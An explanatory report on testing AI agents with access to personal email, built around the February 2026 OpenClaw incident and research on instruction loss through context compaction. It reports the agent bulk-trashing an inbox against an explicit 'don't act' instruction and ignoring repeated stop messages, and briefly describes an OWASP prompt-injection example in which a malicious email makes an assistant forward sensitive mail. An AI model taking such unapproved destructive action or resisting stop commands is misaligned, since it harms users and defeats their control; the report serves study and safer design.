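# Testing AI agents on personal data: norms for safety researchers

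## What it means to test an AI agent on personal data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so besides producing text it can read a mailbox, delete a message, send a reply or buy something. People test how an agent handles private information by trying it on invented messages, on accounts they open for the test, or on somebody's real account. People began to argue publicly about this choice in February 2026, when an agent bulk-deleted the email of Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

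### From chatbot to agent

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) divides an agent's abilities into planning, memory and tool use. In planning, the model writes out some reasoning, requests an action, receives the result and repeats these steps until the job is done. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Tools perform the requested actions, because the model itself produces only text. A separate program takes a line such as "move these messages to the trash" and makes the change in the account. Jin and colleagues identify this layer as the place where a mistake in the model's reasoning becomes an action on a real system.

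OpenClaw, the agent Yue was using, is an open-source program of this type. According to its FAQ, people run it on their own hardware and talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Users choose its language model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, or run locally. An independent nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, looks after the project. OpenAI donates to the foundation and employs OpenClaw's creator but, according to the FAQ, does not own or direct the project. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that the program had more than 250,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within four months of its release, and that a growing share of its users have no technical background. The FAQ lists connecting Gmail among good first projects for newcomers, so giving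 the agent access to one's email is an ordinary use of the product.

### How an agent gets into a mailbox

Qualcomm's *How to connect Gmail to OpenClaw* (2026) takes beginners through the procedure in 20 to 30 minutes. The user creates a project in Google's developer console, turns on access to six services (Gmail, Calendar, Drive, contacts, Sheets and Docs), downloads a credentials file and runs one command that requests access to all six at once. The user then clicks Allow on Google's consent page.

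Google then issues a login token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. The program that links OpenClaw to Google, gog, keeps the token in the computer's password store and sends it with later requests, so the agent can access the account without asking again. The agent can then use gog's commands to search mail, fetch a message, move it to the trash, delete it permanently, write a draft or send mail.

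What a token allows depends on its scope, the set of permissions the user agreed to. Google offers about a dozen scopes for Gmail. The read-only scope covers viewing messages and settings, and another covers only sending. The "modify" scope lets a program read, write and send messages, but not bypass the trash to delete them permanently. Only the full-access scope allows that, and Google tells developers to request it only if their application needs this ability. Google generally advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their application's needs.

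A scope is a strong kind of limit because the mail provider enforces it. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a guide from a vendor of email software, says that a read-only token cannot send even if the program tries. gog also has its own switches that block sending or all changes to the account, but gog enforces these on the user's machine. An agent with free use of the command line could presumably run gog again without them, but gog also offers special builds with the restrictions built in.

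An instruction typed into the chat is weaker than either. "Do not delete until I confirm" is a side constraint, a condition on how the agent may do the task that is meant to hold for the whole session. Nothing outside the model enforces it. OpenClaw's security guide describes guardrails written into a model's standing instructions as "soft guidance only" and points to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes for hard limits.

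The same guide advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, but OpenClaw's defaults are looser. According to the May 2026 version, an agent with a single trusted user runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval, which the project describes as a deliberate choice for convenience. Qualcomm's tutorial is looser still. Beginners who follow it give the agent access to their mail, files and contacts in one click, and the suggested first task is to have the agent email a friend.

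Security bodies call this mismatch "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail but uses a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP recommends a plugin that can only read mail, with read-only permission. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise advises app makers not to give a model a tool for sending email if it does not need to send any.

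### The context window and compaction

A language model works only on the text it receives with each request. The context window is the maximum amount of text it can work on at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one (unrelated to login tokens). OpenClaw's documentation equates 160,000 characters with about 40,000 tokens, or roughly four characters per token.

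Everything in the session takes up space in the context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* lists the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the whole message history, and every tool call with its result. For an agent working on a mailbox, the results include the emails it has opened. An email of 4,000 characters uses about 1,000 tokens.

When the window is nearly full, the program usually makes room by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the program sends the older messages to a model to summarise, saves the summary, and from then on gives the working model that summary and the most recent messages. The full history stays on disk, but the working model no longer receives it. With a window of one million tokens, compaction starts at 750,000 tokens, which is about 750 emails of that size if the agent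 reads them whole and little else takes up space.

A side constraint from the start of the session survives only if the summary repeats it. OpenClaw tries to prevent such losses, for instance by reserving a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's own older messages and by checking summaries for pending requests. According to the documentation, if the checks keep failing, OpenClaw uses a "deliberately lossy" fallback that may drop older details and pending requests from the model's context, and it warns the user. If the request for a summary times out, OpenClaw can remove older messages without summarising them, and it posts no notice in the chat. OpenClaw changes quickly, so these details may not match how it worked in February 2026. Summarisation still matters for testing, because a session with a few dozen short emails may never trigger it.

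### Invented mail, test accounts and live mailboxes

Synthetic data consists of messages, files and people that a researcher invents for the test. No real person's information is at risk, the researcher knows exactly what is in the test mailbox, and anyone can run the test again from the same starting point. But synthetic data may lack the bulk and disorder of a mailbox that someone has used for fifteen years.

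A test account is an account on a real service, such as Gmail, that researchers open and control for a study. The messages in it can be invented, but the service works as it does for any other user, including the trash folder, search and outgoing mail. Test accounts are fairly easy to set up. OpenClaw's *Gmail Gog Setup*, a set of instructions for agents on the project's community hub, covers giving an agent its own new mailbox.

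Live personal data is real information about identifiable people in an account that is in use. There is a lot of it, it is disorderly, and what an agent does with it has real consequences. A copy of a real mailbox is a middle option between a test account and a live one, though debate tends to overlook it. Making a copy is feasible because gog has commands to back up and export mail. The agent can then alter or delete messages in the copy without affecting the original, but the information is just as private.

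Researchers often speak of "sandboxing" such tests, which means running them in an environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. In some products the word covers less than that. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the feature is off by default. When switched on, it runs the agent's tools inside an isolated container, while the central program stays on the host machine. This protects files and processes on the computer, though the copy of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* packaged with the software describes it as "not a perfect security boundary". It does little for a mailbox, which is on Google's servers. The standard container has no network connection, so it cannot reach Gmail at all. Once the user gives it network access and a login token, the container no longer protects the messages in the mailbox. A sandbox for email therefore needs a stand-in for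 the email service, or at least an account with nothing important in it.

### The other people in the inbox

An inbox is mostly other people's writing. It holds what friends wrote about their health or marriages and what colleagues sent in confidence, along with invoices, addresses and attachments. The accompanying calendar and contact list add meetings and phone numbers. The account owner grants access by clicking Allow, but nobody asks the owner's correspondents for permission.

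Even without an attacker or a malfunction, correspondents' words also travel further than the phrase "runs on your own machine" suggests. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, model traffic goes to the user's chosen provider. Unless the user runs a local model, then, every email the agent opens passes to an outside company. OpenClaw also keeps session transcripts on disk, and according to its security guide, any program or person with access to those files can read them. A detail from one person's email can also end up in a compaction summary or a memory file and reappear in an unrelated task. Jin and colleagues count this mixing of information across contexts among the main privacy problems of such systems.

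### Private use, staff trials and planned studies

Public debate tends to run together three activities that look alike from outside.

The simplest case is private use. A person who works on AI safety connects an agent to her own mailbox because she wants her mail sorted, with no hypothesis and no plan to write up the results. Her duties are plausibly those of any careful user: to keep a backup, grant the agent the narrowest scope, and consider what the people who wrote to her would accept. Her job might raise the standard, because she knows more than most users about how agents fail, and others may take her set-up as a sign that it is safe. But her job doesn't make her use of household software research, and specialists who never used ordinary products would understand them less well. It seems fair to expect her to foresee more problems than most users, but not to treat her as a researcher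 conducting a study on her friends.

In an informal trial, staff try a product on their own work to see whether it is any good. An employer backs the trial, and the mail includes the affairs of colleagues and customers. Staff therefore need the employer's permission, and they must keep existing promises of confidentiality. They must also keep work and personal data separate. OpenClaw's security guide allows a company team to share an agent if it is used only for business, runs on a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts, and is never signed in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account.

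A planned study has a question, a written protocol and a record of what happened, and is usually meant for publication. The researchers have had time to think, so one can expect more of them. They should be able to explain why invented data would not answer the question. They should decide beforehand who has to consent, what they will store, when they will stop the agent and who outside the team will check the plan. Whether these duties are reasonable is a separate question from whether the law or a professional rule imposes them.

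The line between private use and research is not sharp. OpenClaw's security guide calls the software "both a product and an experiment", which makes every user something of a test subject. Someone may start by having an agent sort her own mail, then begin varying the instructions and noting the results. At that point she is doing research, whether or not she calls it that. The opposite mistake, treating private use as research, is probably more common. When a private user posts an account of a mishap, others can learn from it as evidence, but the post does not turn her use of the agent into a badly designed experiment. What she intended and planned before the agent started is a better guide to which duties applied than whether she later wrote about it.

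### Loss, disclosure and unwanted action

Giving an agent access to a mailbox can lead to three kinds of harm. Data can disappear, it can reach someone who should not have it, or the agent can do something to other people that the account owner never wanted, such as sending a message or cancelling a meeting.

Security writers classify the risks differently. Jin and colleagues, describing an attacker's possible aims, separate data theft from "destructive execution", which includes both file deletion and unauthorised messages. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in advice about assistants with access to personal accounts, lists exposure of sensitive information separately from actions the user did not intend, and notes that either can result from a trick or a mistake. Zheng and colleagues treat loss through the agent's own error as a separate risk. In their example, a user asks the agent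 to organise and archive old emails, and the agent classes many of them as expired and deletes them without checking.

When testing an agent, it helps to distinguish deleting data from sending it, because the two harm different people and need different remedies. Deletion mainly harms the account owner, and a backup repairs most of the damage. Disclosure mostly harms the owner's correspondents, and a backup cannot undo it. An unwanted message affects whoever receives it, and the sender can at best apologise. A precaution against one of these harms may do nothing about another, as a comparison of common set-ups shows.

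| Set-up | Loss of data | Disclosure of data | Unwanted action towards others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, tools without a network connection | Nothing of value to lose | No real person's information | Nobody within reach |
| Test account on a real service | Test material only | Little, unless outsiders write to it | Possible: outgoing mail reaches real addresses |
| Copy of a real mailbox, tools without a network connection | Original survives | Possible, through the model provider and stored transcripts | Nobody within reach |
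| Live account, read-only token | Not through the mail service | Possible | Not through the mail service, though other tools may allow it |
| Live account, full access | Possible, including permanent deletion | Possible | Possible |

The read-only row is the most likely to mislead. A read-only token would prevent a mass deletion but would barely reduce the exposure of correspondents.

Three questions remain. Should safety researchers test agents on real personal data and, if so, under what conditions? What must a sandboxed test contain for its result to be evidence of how an agent would behave in a real mailbox? What do researchers do differently after a test or a private mishap draws public criticism?

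## The deletion of Summer Yue's email in February 2026

Almost everything publicly known about this incident comes from Summer Yue. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox. She added screenshots of her chat with the agent and answered some of the questions that followed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied her post and her explanation to his weblog, with a description of a screenshot that gives the time of each of her messages.

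### From the toy inbox to the real one

Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and gave it instructions from her phone through a chat app. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, a small and unimportant mailbox. She then asked it to work on her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts at the time. "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete," she wrote, and told it not to act until she told it to.

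Making suggestions requires only permission to read. The agent went on to move messages, so its login token must have allowed changes as well.

The agent did not wait for approval. Willison describes a series of commands it ran through gog, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there.

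Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the exchange that followed. Yue reminded the agent that she had told it not to act without her approval, and asked whether it remembered. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," the agent replied. It apologised for having "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan. It also told her that it had added a rule to MEMORY.md, a file of lasting notes, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Notes in this file survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware, but the new rule is still only an instruction, like the one the agent had just broken.

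Yue said the deletion happened because her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction.

### Private use, not a study

Yue said the deletion was a mistake, though some readers assumed that an alignment director must have been running an experiment. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, software developer Michael Kove asked her whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," Yue answered. She explained that she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked on her toy inbox for weeks.

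Her answer and what is known of the set-up suggest that she was using OpenClaw privately. Tom's Hardware and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* both report that the mail was personal. IBTimes UK refers to her "professional correspondence", but nothing in the posts it quotes supports that. No outlet reports that Meta asked her to try the product or that she used it on company mail, so there is no reason to call it a staff trial. Several articles say that she was "testing" OpenClaw, but this is true only in the sense that anyone tests a new product. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, more accurately describes her as "fiddling" with it.

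It is therefore fair to hold Yue to the standard of a careful and unusually well-informed user. She had worked at Google for more than five years and then at Scale AI before she joined Meta. She sensibly started with a mailbox that did not matter. However, she neglected another precaution when she gave the agent permission to change her mail for a job that only involved reading it. It is unknown whether she had a backup.

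### Many reports from a single source

News outlets in several countries repeated Yue's account, but none appears to have examined her computer or the agent's logs. No independent engineer appears to have published a technical review.

Two public databases list the incident, and neither adds new evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one Business Insider article. The database's editors created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event. According to the entry, the agent "attempted to delete" emails. This wording is more cautious than the agent's own reply, which said it had already trashed them.

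The other database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, whose monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails and classifies the event as an incident with harm to property. The text is labelled as AI-generated. A separate entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), covers the deletion of "user emails and hard drive data" along with a security flaw in OpenClaw. Yue's posts mention no hard drive, so this entry may combine her case with others. Both databases and the news articles repeat Yue's account, so they are not separate confirmations of it.

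Yue does not appear to have published a fuller account since, and Meta does not appear to have commented. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI hired that month, responded in general terms. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Директор по поведению ИИ в Meta потеряла более 200 писем*, he said his current priority was further safety mechanisms.

### How much mail the agent removed

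Reports of the damage range from about 200 messages to the whole inbox. The Insider and TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) report more than 200 deleted emails. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished, and Tom's Hardware that the agent started to wipe the entire inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who told a conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* gives the loss as "all her emails" in one paragraph and "hundreds" in another.

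The best-supported estimate of the number of deleted emails is "hundreds", the word the agent used in the reply that Yue published. But this is a language model's description of its own work, and nobody appears to have checked it against the mailbox. A figure of a little over 200 would fit that description, but Yue's posts, as quoted in the press, give no number and do not support "thousands". A completely empty inbox is also unlikely, because the "nuclear option" excluded recent messages and those on the list of mail to keep, and Yue stopped the agent before it finished.

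"Deleted" is a loose word for what happened. In its reply, the agent mentioned trashing and archiving. Archiving a Gmail message removes it from the inbox but keeps it in the account. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says that trashed messages stay in the trash for 30 days, during which users can recover them themselves. gog can also delete messages permanently, but permanent deletion appears in neither the agent's reply nor the commands that Willison describes.

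Yue could therefore probably have recovered everything, although separating the messages the agent had archived from those she had archived herself might have been tedious. None of the coverage establishes whether she did. The agent moved a large amount of mail against her instructions, but it hasn't been proven that any data was permanently lost. There is also no report that the agent sent anything to Yue's correspondents.

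### Whether compaction was the cause

Yue's diagnosis is plausible, because a big inbox soon fills the context window and the summary may then leave out a condition. Tom's Hardware overstates the risk when it calls it "borderline guaranteed" that the agent would lose an instruction given in the chat, because a summary can repeat the instruction.

Yue did not explain how she knew that the summary had left out her instruction. If the February version of OpenClaw kept summaries and session histories on disk, as the current one does, anyone with access to her Mac mini may still be able to check whether compaction took place before the deletions began and whether the summary contained the instruction.

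Yue was unsure about part of the explanation. When someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had already removed all such instructions she could find from its settings files. She wrote that she might have missed one, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* is one of the few reports to include this exchange.

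Her doubt matters because a lost prohibition does not fully explain the behaviour. Yue had asked for suggestions, so the agent must have got the task of clearing the inbox from somewhere else. It could have come from a leftover "be proactive" instruction, or from the archiving already under way in her other accounts, if the summary merged that job with the new request. Both explanations are guesses, but they would call for different remedies.

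The agent's reply, "Yes, I remember," is weak evidence against Yue's diagnosis of compaction. LatestLY takes the reply at face value and reports that the agent consciously broke the rule, which would mean that the instruction was still available to the model and Yue's diagnosis is wrong. But her question had just restated the rule, so the model could agree that the rule existed without having retained it. A language model can write a convincing apology from the current conversation without any record of what it was working from an hour earlier. The agent's promise that "it won't happen again" is also weak evidence about its future behaviour.

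### Why the stop messages failed

Even if compaction erased the original instruction, that would not explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Her messages to stop were new, and compaction is designed to leave the most recent part of a conversation intact.

A better explanation is that OpenClaw recognises a chat message as a stop command only if the message consists of a listed phrase and nothing else. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes an X user who told Yue that a plain "stop" would have aborted the agent's work, though she might have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. Yue's screenshots don't show her sending that word by itself.

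OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list in version 2026.2.24, which is numbered for the day after Yue's post. According to the release notes, the new version adds "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", and it accepts punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". Two of Yue's three attempts would therefore work in the new version. "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail, because the program still requires an exact match. The notes do not name Yue, but the wording and timing make it very likely that her case prompted the change. The Openclaw Newsletter of 25 February lists both the incident and the release.

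These notes are also the nearest thing to independent support for Yue's story. PC Gamer suggested that she might have made it up, partly because it seemed odd that she hadn't tried a simple "stop". If the developers had to add two of her phrases to the list, those phrases presumably did nothing in the version she was using, as her screenshots show.

It is less clear what happened to the unrecognised messages. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Or, as the comment about looping suggests, the agent may have started a single command that repeats a deletion until no old mail is left. The computer would run such a command without calling the model between rounds, so even a model that had received "Do not do that" could have stopped the deletions only by issuing a new command to end the loop.

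The Indian Express reports that Yue had no simple way to switch the agent off remotely. OpenClaw did have one, but it required exact wording that Yue evidently did not know. This fault would have been just as serious without compaction, because a user may need to stop an agent for many reasons.

### What a single case can establish

If Yue's account is broadly accurate, it shows that an agent that had behaved well for weeks can take bulk action in a real mailbox against an explicit instruction and continue despite several plain requests to stop. The case also suggested a hypothesis that others could test, that a large mailbox makes an agent lose instructions it follows in a small one.

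The incident cannot show how common the problem is. Nobody knows how many people gave OpenClaw a similar job in the same month without trouble, and they had little reason to post about it. In the passages the press quotes from her posts, Yue also doesn't name the language model she was using, so it is unclear whether another model would have behaved the same way.

The incident also doesn't show what caused the deletion, because too much changed at once. The real inbox was larger than the toy inbox and was a different account with different mail. The agent was already archiving messages elsewhere when the request arrived, and Yue had edited its standing instructions at some point before the incident. Any of these differences might have contributed. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to run the same task many times and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with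 a live inbox that the agent alters on every run.

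## Experiments on why a small test inbox gave false assurance

Prompted by Yue's case, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent work repeatedly through a mailbox that they could reset after every run. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that the agent never deleted anything before compaction but often deleted mail without permission afterwards. A small inbox may never trigger compaction.

### The inbox experiment

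The mailbox contained 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues took 31 of them from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, and 429 from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real email from a collapsed energy company. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and had tools for listing, reading, deleting and sending email. Nothing in the software blocked deletion. The opening message asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added, "don't act until I tell you to".

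A script then played the user. Whenever the agent paused, the script prompted it to keep going and gave the number of messages it had not yet listed. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model compacted it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The script then sent one of five short messages, such as "Continue.", none of which approved a deletion. In a second version, the first message after compaction also repeated the original constraint.

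Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted at least one email in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the constraint. When the script repeated the constraint, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The drop from 30 to 13 is the experiment's best evidence that the missing instruction caused deletions, because both versions started from the same summaries and the same mailbox. Comparing deletions before and after compaction gives weaker evidence. By the time of compaction the agent had also read much of the mailbox, and an agent may be more inclined to start deleting near the end of a review. Wang and colleagues do not report any inbox sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, which would have separated the two explanations.

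The 13 remaining failures show that a model can disobey an instruction it has just received. In one type of failure, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to compaction with 20 random seeds (starting values for the random choices in a model's output), then continued each run five times, once with each short message. The resulting 100 sessions are therefore not independent trials, and "0 of 100" before compaction means 0 of 20. After compaction, the five continuations of a run share one summary, so they are likely to have similar outcomes. The constraint survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 of the 100 sessions.

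This makes the 30% figure less precise than it looks. With 100 independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 40%. If all five continuations of a session always ended the same way, the experiment would amount to only 20 independent trials, and the interval would run from about 15% to 52%. Even 15% is a high rate for an agent with access to someone's mail.

### How often a summary keeps an instruction

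Wang and colleagues also measured the loss of instructions on a larger scale. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as using metric units or showing the user a message before sending it. They inserted each one into long histories taken from everyday conversations with ChatGPT, an agent's work with tools, and long web research sessions. They then compacted the histories with several methods and took two measurements.

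The first, retention, is whether the compacted text still contains the constraint as an instruction, in any wording. GPT-5.4 judged this for each summary. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's judgements and agreed with it on all 50.

The second, compliance, records whether a model then behaves as the constraint requires. In the main test, the model had to choose between two answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. A model that has never seen the constraint picks that answer about half the time, so a compliance score of 55% means very little. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

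effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated after compaction − compliance without the constraint)

For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summarising prompt, the three rates on the tool-use histories were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%. After compaction, the constraint therefore had about 28% (14.6 ÷ 52.3) of the effect it could have had.

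Average retention was 17%, the mean of 24 combinations of method and source that ranged from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight methods do not write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, the other removes words it rates as unimportant, and both retained almost nothing. The downloadable models that did write summaries averaged about 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model tested on longer histories, averaged about 50%. The 17% average is therefore not an estimate of how often any particular product retains an instruction.

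The effect of length matters more for the toy inbox. On the histories of work with tools, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Summaries hardly grew with the history. With the same model and prompt, they averaged 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000. Each token of summary had to cover about 19 tokens of the shorter history but nearly 160 of the longer one, so a single sentence from the user was much easier to lose.

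The position of the constraint also mattered. At 100,000 tokens, the same combination kept 80% of constraints from the user's latest message and 36% of those from the first. People usually state their conditions when they assign a job, so if the job runs long, those conditions are more likely to be lost than later ones.

### Fifty messages and two hundred

A small inbox can hide the problem because it may not contain enough text to trigger compaction. Suppose an average message takes up 500 tokens and compaction starts at 100,000 tokens (both figures are illustrative). An inbox of 50 messages then takes up only 25,000 tokens, even if the agent reads every message in full. In a large inbox, the agent reaches the threshold after reading about 200 messages.

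The threshold depends on the mail and the software. Wang and colleagues' emails averaged about 340 tokens, which would put the threshold at roughly 290 messages. OpenClaw's threshold for a very large context window is far higher. An inbox of 50 messages stays well below all of these thresholds.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent starts each job with an empty context window. If Yue kept one chat session going for weeks, many small jobs could have filled the window, and compaction could have happened while she was still using the toy inbox. Conversely, an agent that opens only ten messages in a huge mailbox has a short session. Mailbox size matters mainly because it affects how much text the agent reads.

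### What a run of clean tests proves

Yue trusted her agent because it had worked well for weeks. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much confidence such a record justifies. If a system has had no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The upper bound is therefore 3% after 100 clean runs and 1% after 300. For Wang and colleagues' 20 distinct sessions before compaction, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%, so the lack of failures in those sessions does not establish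 that the agent was safe before compaction.

The rule holds only for the conditions tested. Three hundred clean sessions with a 50-message inbox show that the agent probably fails in fewer than 1% of sessions with an inbox that size. If compaction never occurred in those sessions, they provide no bound on failures after compaction. Running 3,000 clean sessions of the same kind would lower the 1% bound to 0.1%, but failures after compaction would remain untested.

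Adding more runs helps little unless the test matches real use in mailbox size and session length. If an agent deletes mail without permission in 30% of long sessions, the chance that ten independent long sessions all pass is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. Ten realistic runs would almost certainly reveal a problem that thousands of short ones would miss.

### Compaction or the missing instruction

Three other papers help separate the effect of compaction from the effect of losing an instruction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) and *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when a rule disappears from their context. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) mainly counted how many rules survive compression.

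| Study | Set-up | Models | How the rule was lost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox experiment | Agent reviews 460 emails and may only suggest deletions | gpt-oss-120b | The model's own summary left it out | Deletions in 0 of 100 sessions before compaction and 30 of 100 after |
| Chen | Nine tasks in which a later request conflicts with an earlier rule | Seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini | The model's own summary left it out | Violations in 0% of episodes with the full history and 30% after compaction |
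| Ying and colleagues | Simulated office and technical work in 16 areas | Five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The researchers left it out on purpose | On four tasks, violations in 0% of runs with the rule in the summary and 87% without it |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Repeated compression of 20 real instruction files for agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the main result | The model's compression removed it | 53% of safety rules left after one round and 10% after five |

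Chen gives the agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, fills the session with harmless work, and then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call takes the forbidden action. On average, agents took it 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

A violation in Chen's test is less alarming than one in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, because in Chen's test the user has just asked for the forbidden action. Models that never saw the rule carried out such requests in 47% of episodes. In the inbox experiment, nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so it is closer to Yue's case.

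To isolate the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test across ten areas of work. Agents whose summaries omitted the rules took forbidden actions in 62% of 250 runs, but took none when the researchers repeated the jobs with the original instructions in view. On four of the jobs, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the rules, and the agents again took no forbidden actions.

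These experiments indicate that compaction does damage mainly by removing instructions. The 87% rate in Ying and colleagues' study measures what agents do once a rule is gone. It doesn't measure how often compaction removes a rule, because the researchers built the omission into the test. They also chose four jobs that had already produced many failures. Across all ten jobs, the rate ranged from 20% to 100%.

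Agents also sometimes broke rules they could still see. In an earlier part of the same study, which used six other jobs, they did so in 28 of 300 runs when they had a tool that made it possible. In another 300 runs, the agents had lost the rules but had no such tool, and they committed no violations. Ying and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.26% for this result, slightly more cautious than the 1% from the rule of three. The bound has little practical meaning here, because an agent with no means of breaking a rule will commit no violations however many times it runs.

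A long history can also weaken an instruction without any compaction. Chen tried to rule this out with an uncompacted history, but that history had only 5,900 tokens. Wang and colleagues' results with longer histories suggest that length matters. With a constraint at the start of an uncompacted history of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 65% of the time, compared with 98% when the constraint came just before the question. For two smaller models, the constraint's position made almost no difference.

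Even so, compaction reduced compliance further. In a version of the test where gpt-oss-120b could write freely and use tools, it complied with the constraint 73% of the time when it had the full history and 32% of the time after compaction. Its behavior met the constraint 28% of the time even when the constraint was absent, so compaction had removed almost all of the constraint's effect.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the loss of the instruction comes from rewriting the history rather than from shortening it. Chen's comparison of compaction methods suggests instead that how the software shortens the history matters less than whether the instruction is still there afterwards. Dropping the oldest turns without rewriting anything led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for ordinary summaries. A method that also shortened the history but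 kept the opening turn led to none.

The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 looked robust in Chen's main test, but when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. With summaries by GLM-5.1, all three agents tested broke it in 7% to 13% of episodes. A product that switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries could therefore become less safe even if the agent stays the same.

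Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures look the most dramatic but need the most qualification. They took files of standing instructions that programmers had written for their agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the text in each round. They asked it to keep every safety rule word for word, yet only 53% of the rules survived the first round. The 10% left after five rounds is less surprising, because five halvings leave about 3% of the original text.

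The test also differs from how Claude Code, the coding agent whose compaction command the researchers used, handles instruction files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program reloads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, so the rules in that file do not depend on the summary. It reloads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent next works on a matching file. The result probably applies better to conditions typed into a chat, as Yue's was, than to rules in instruction files.

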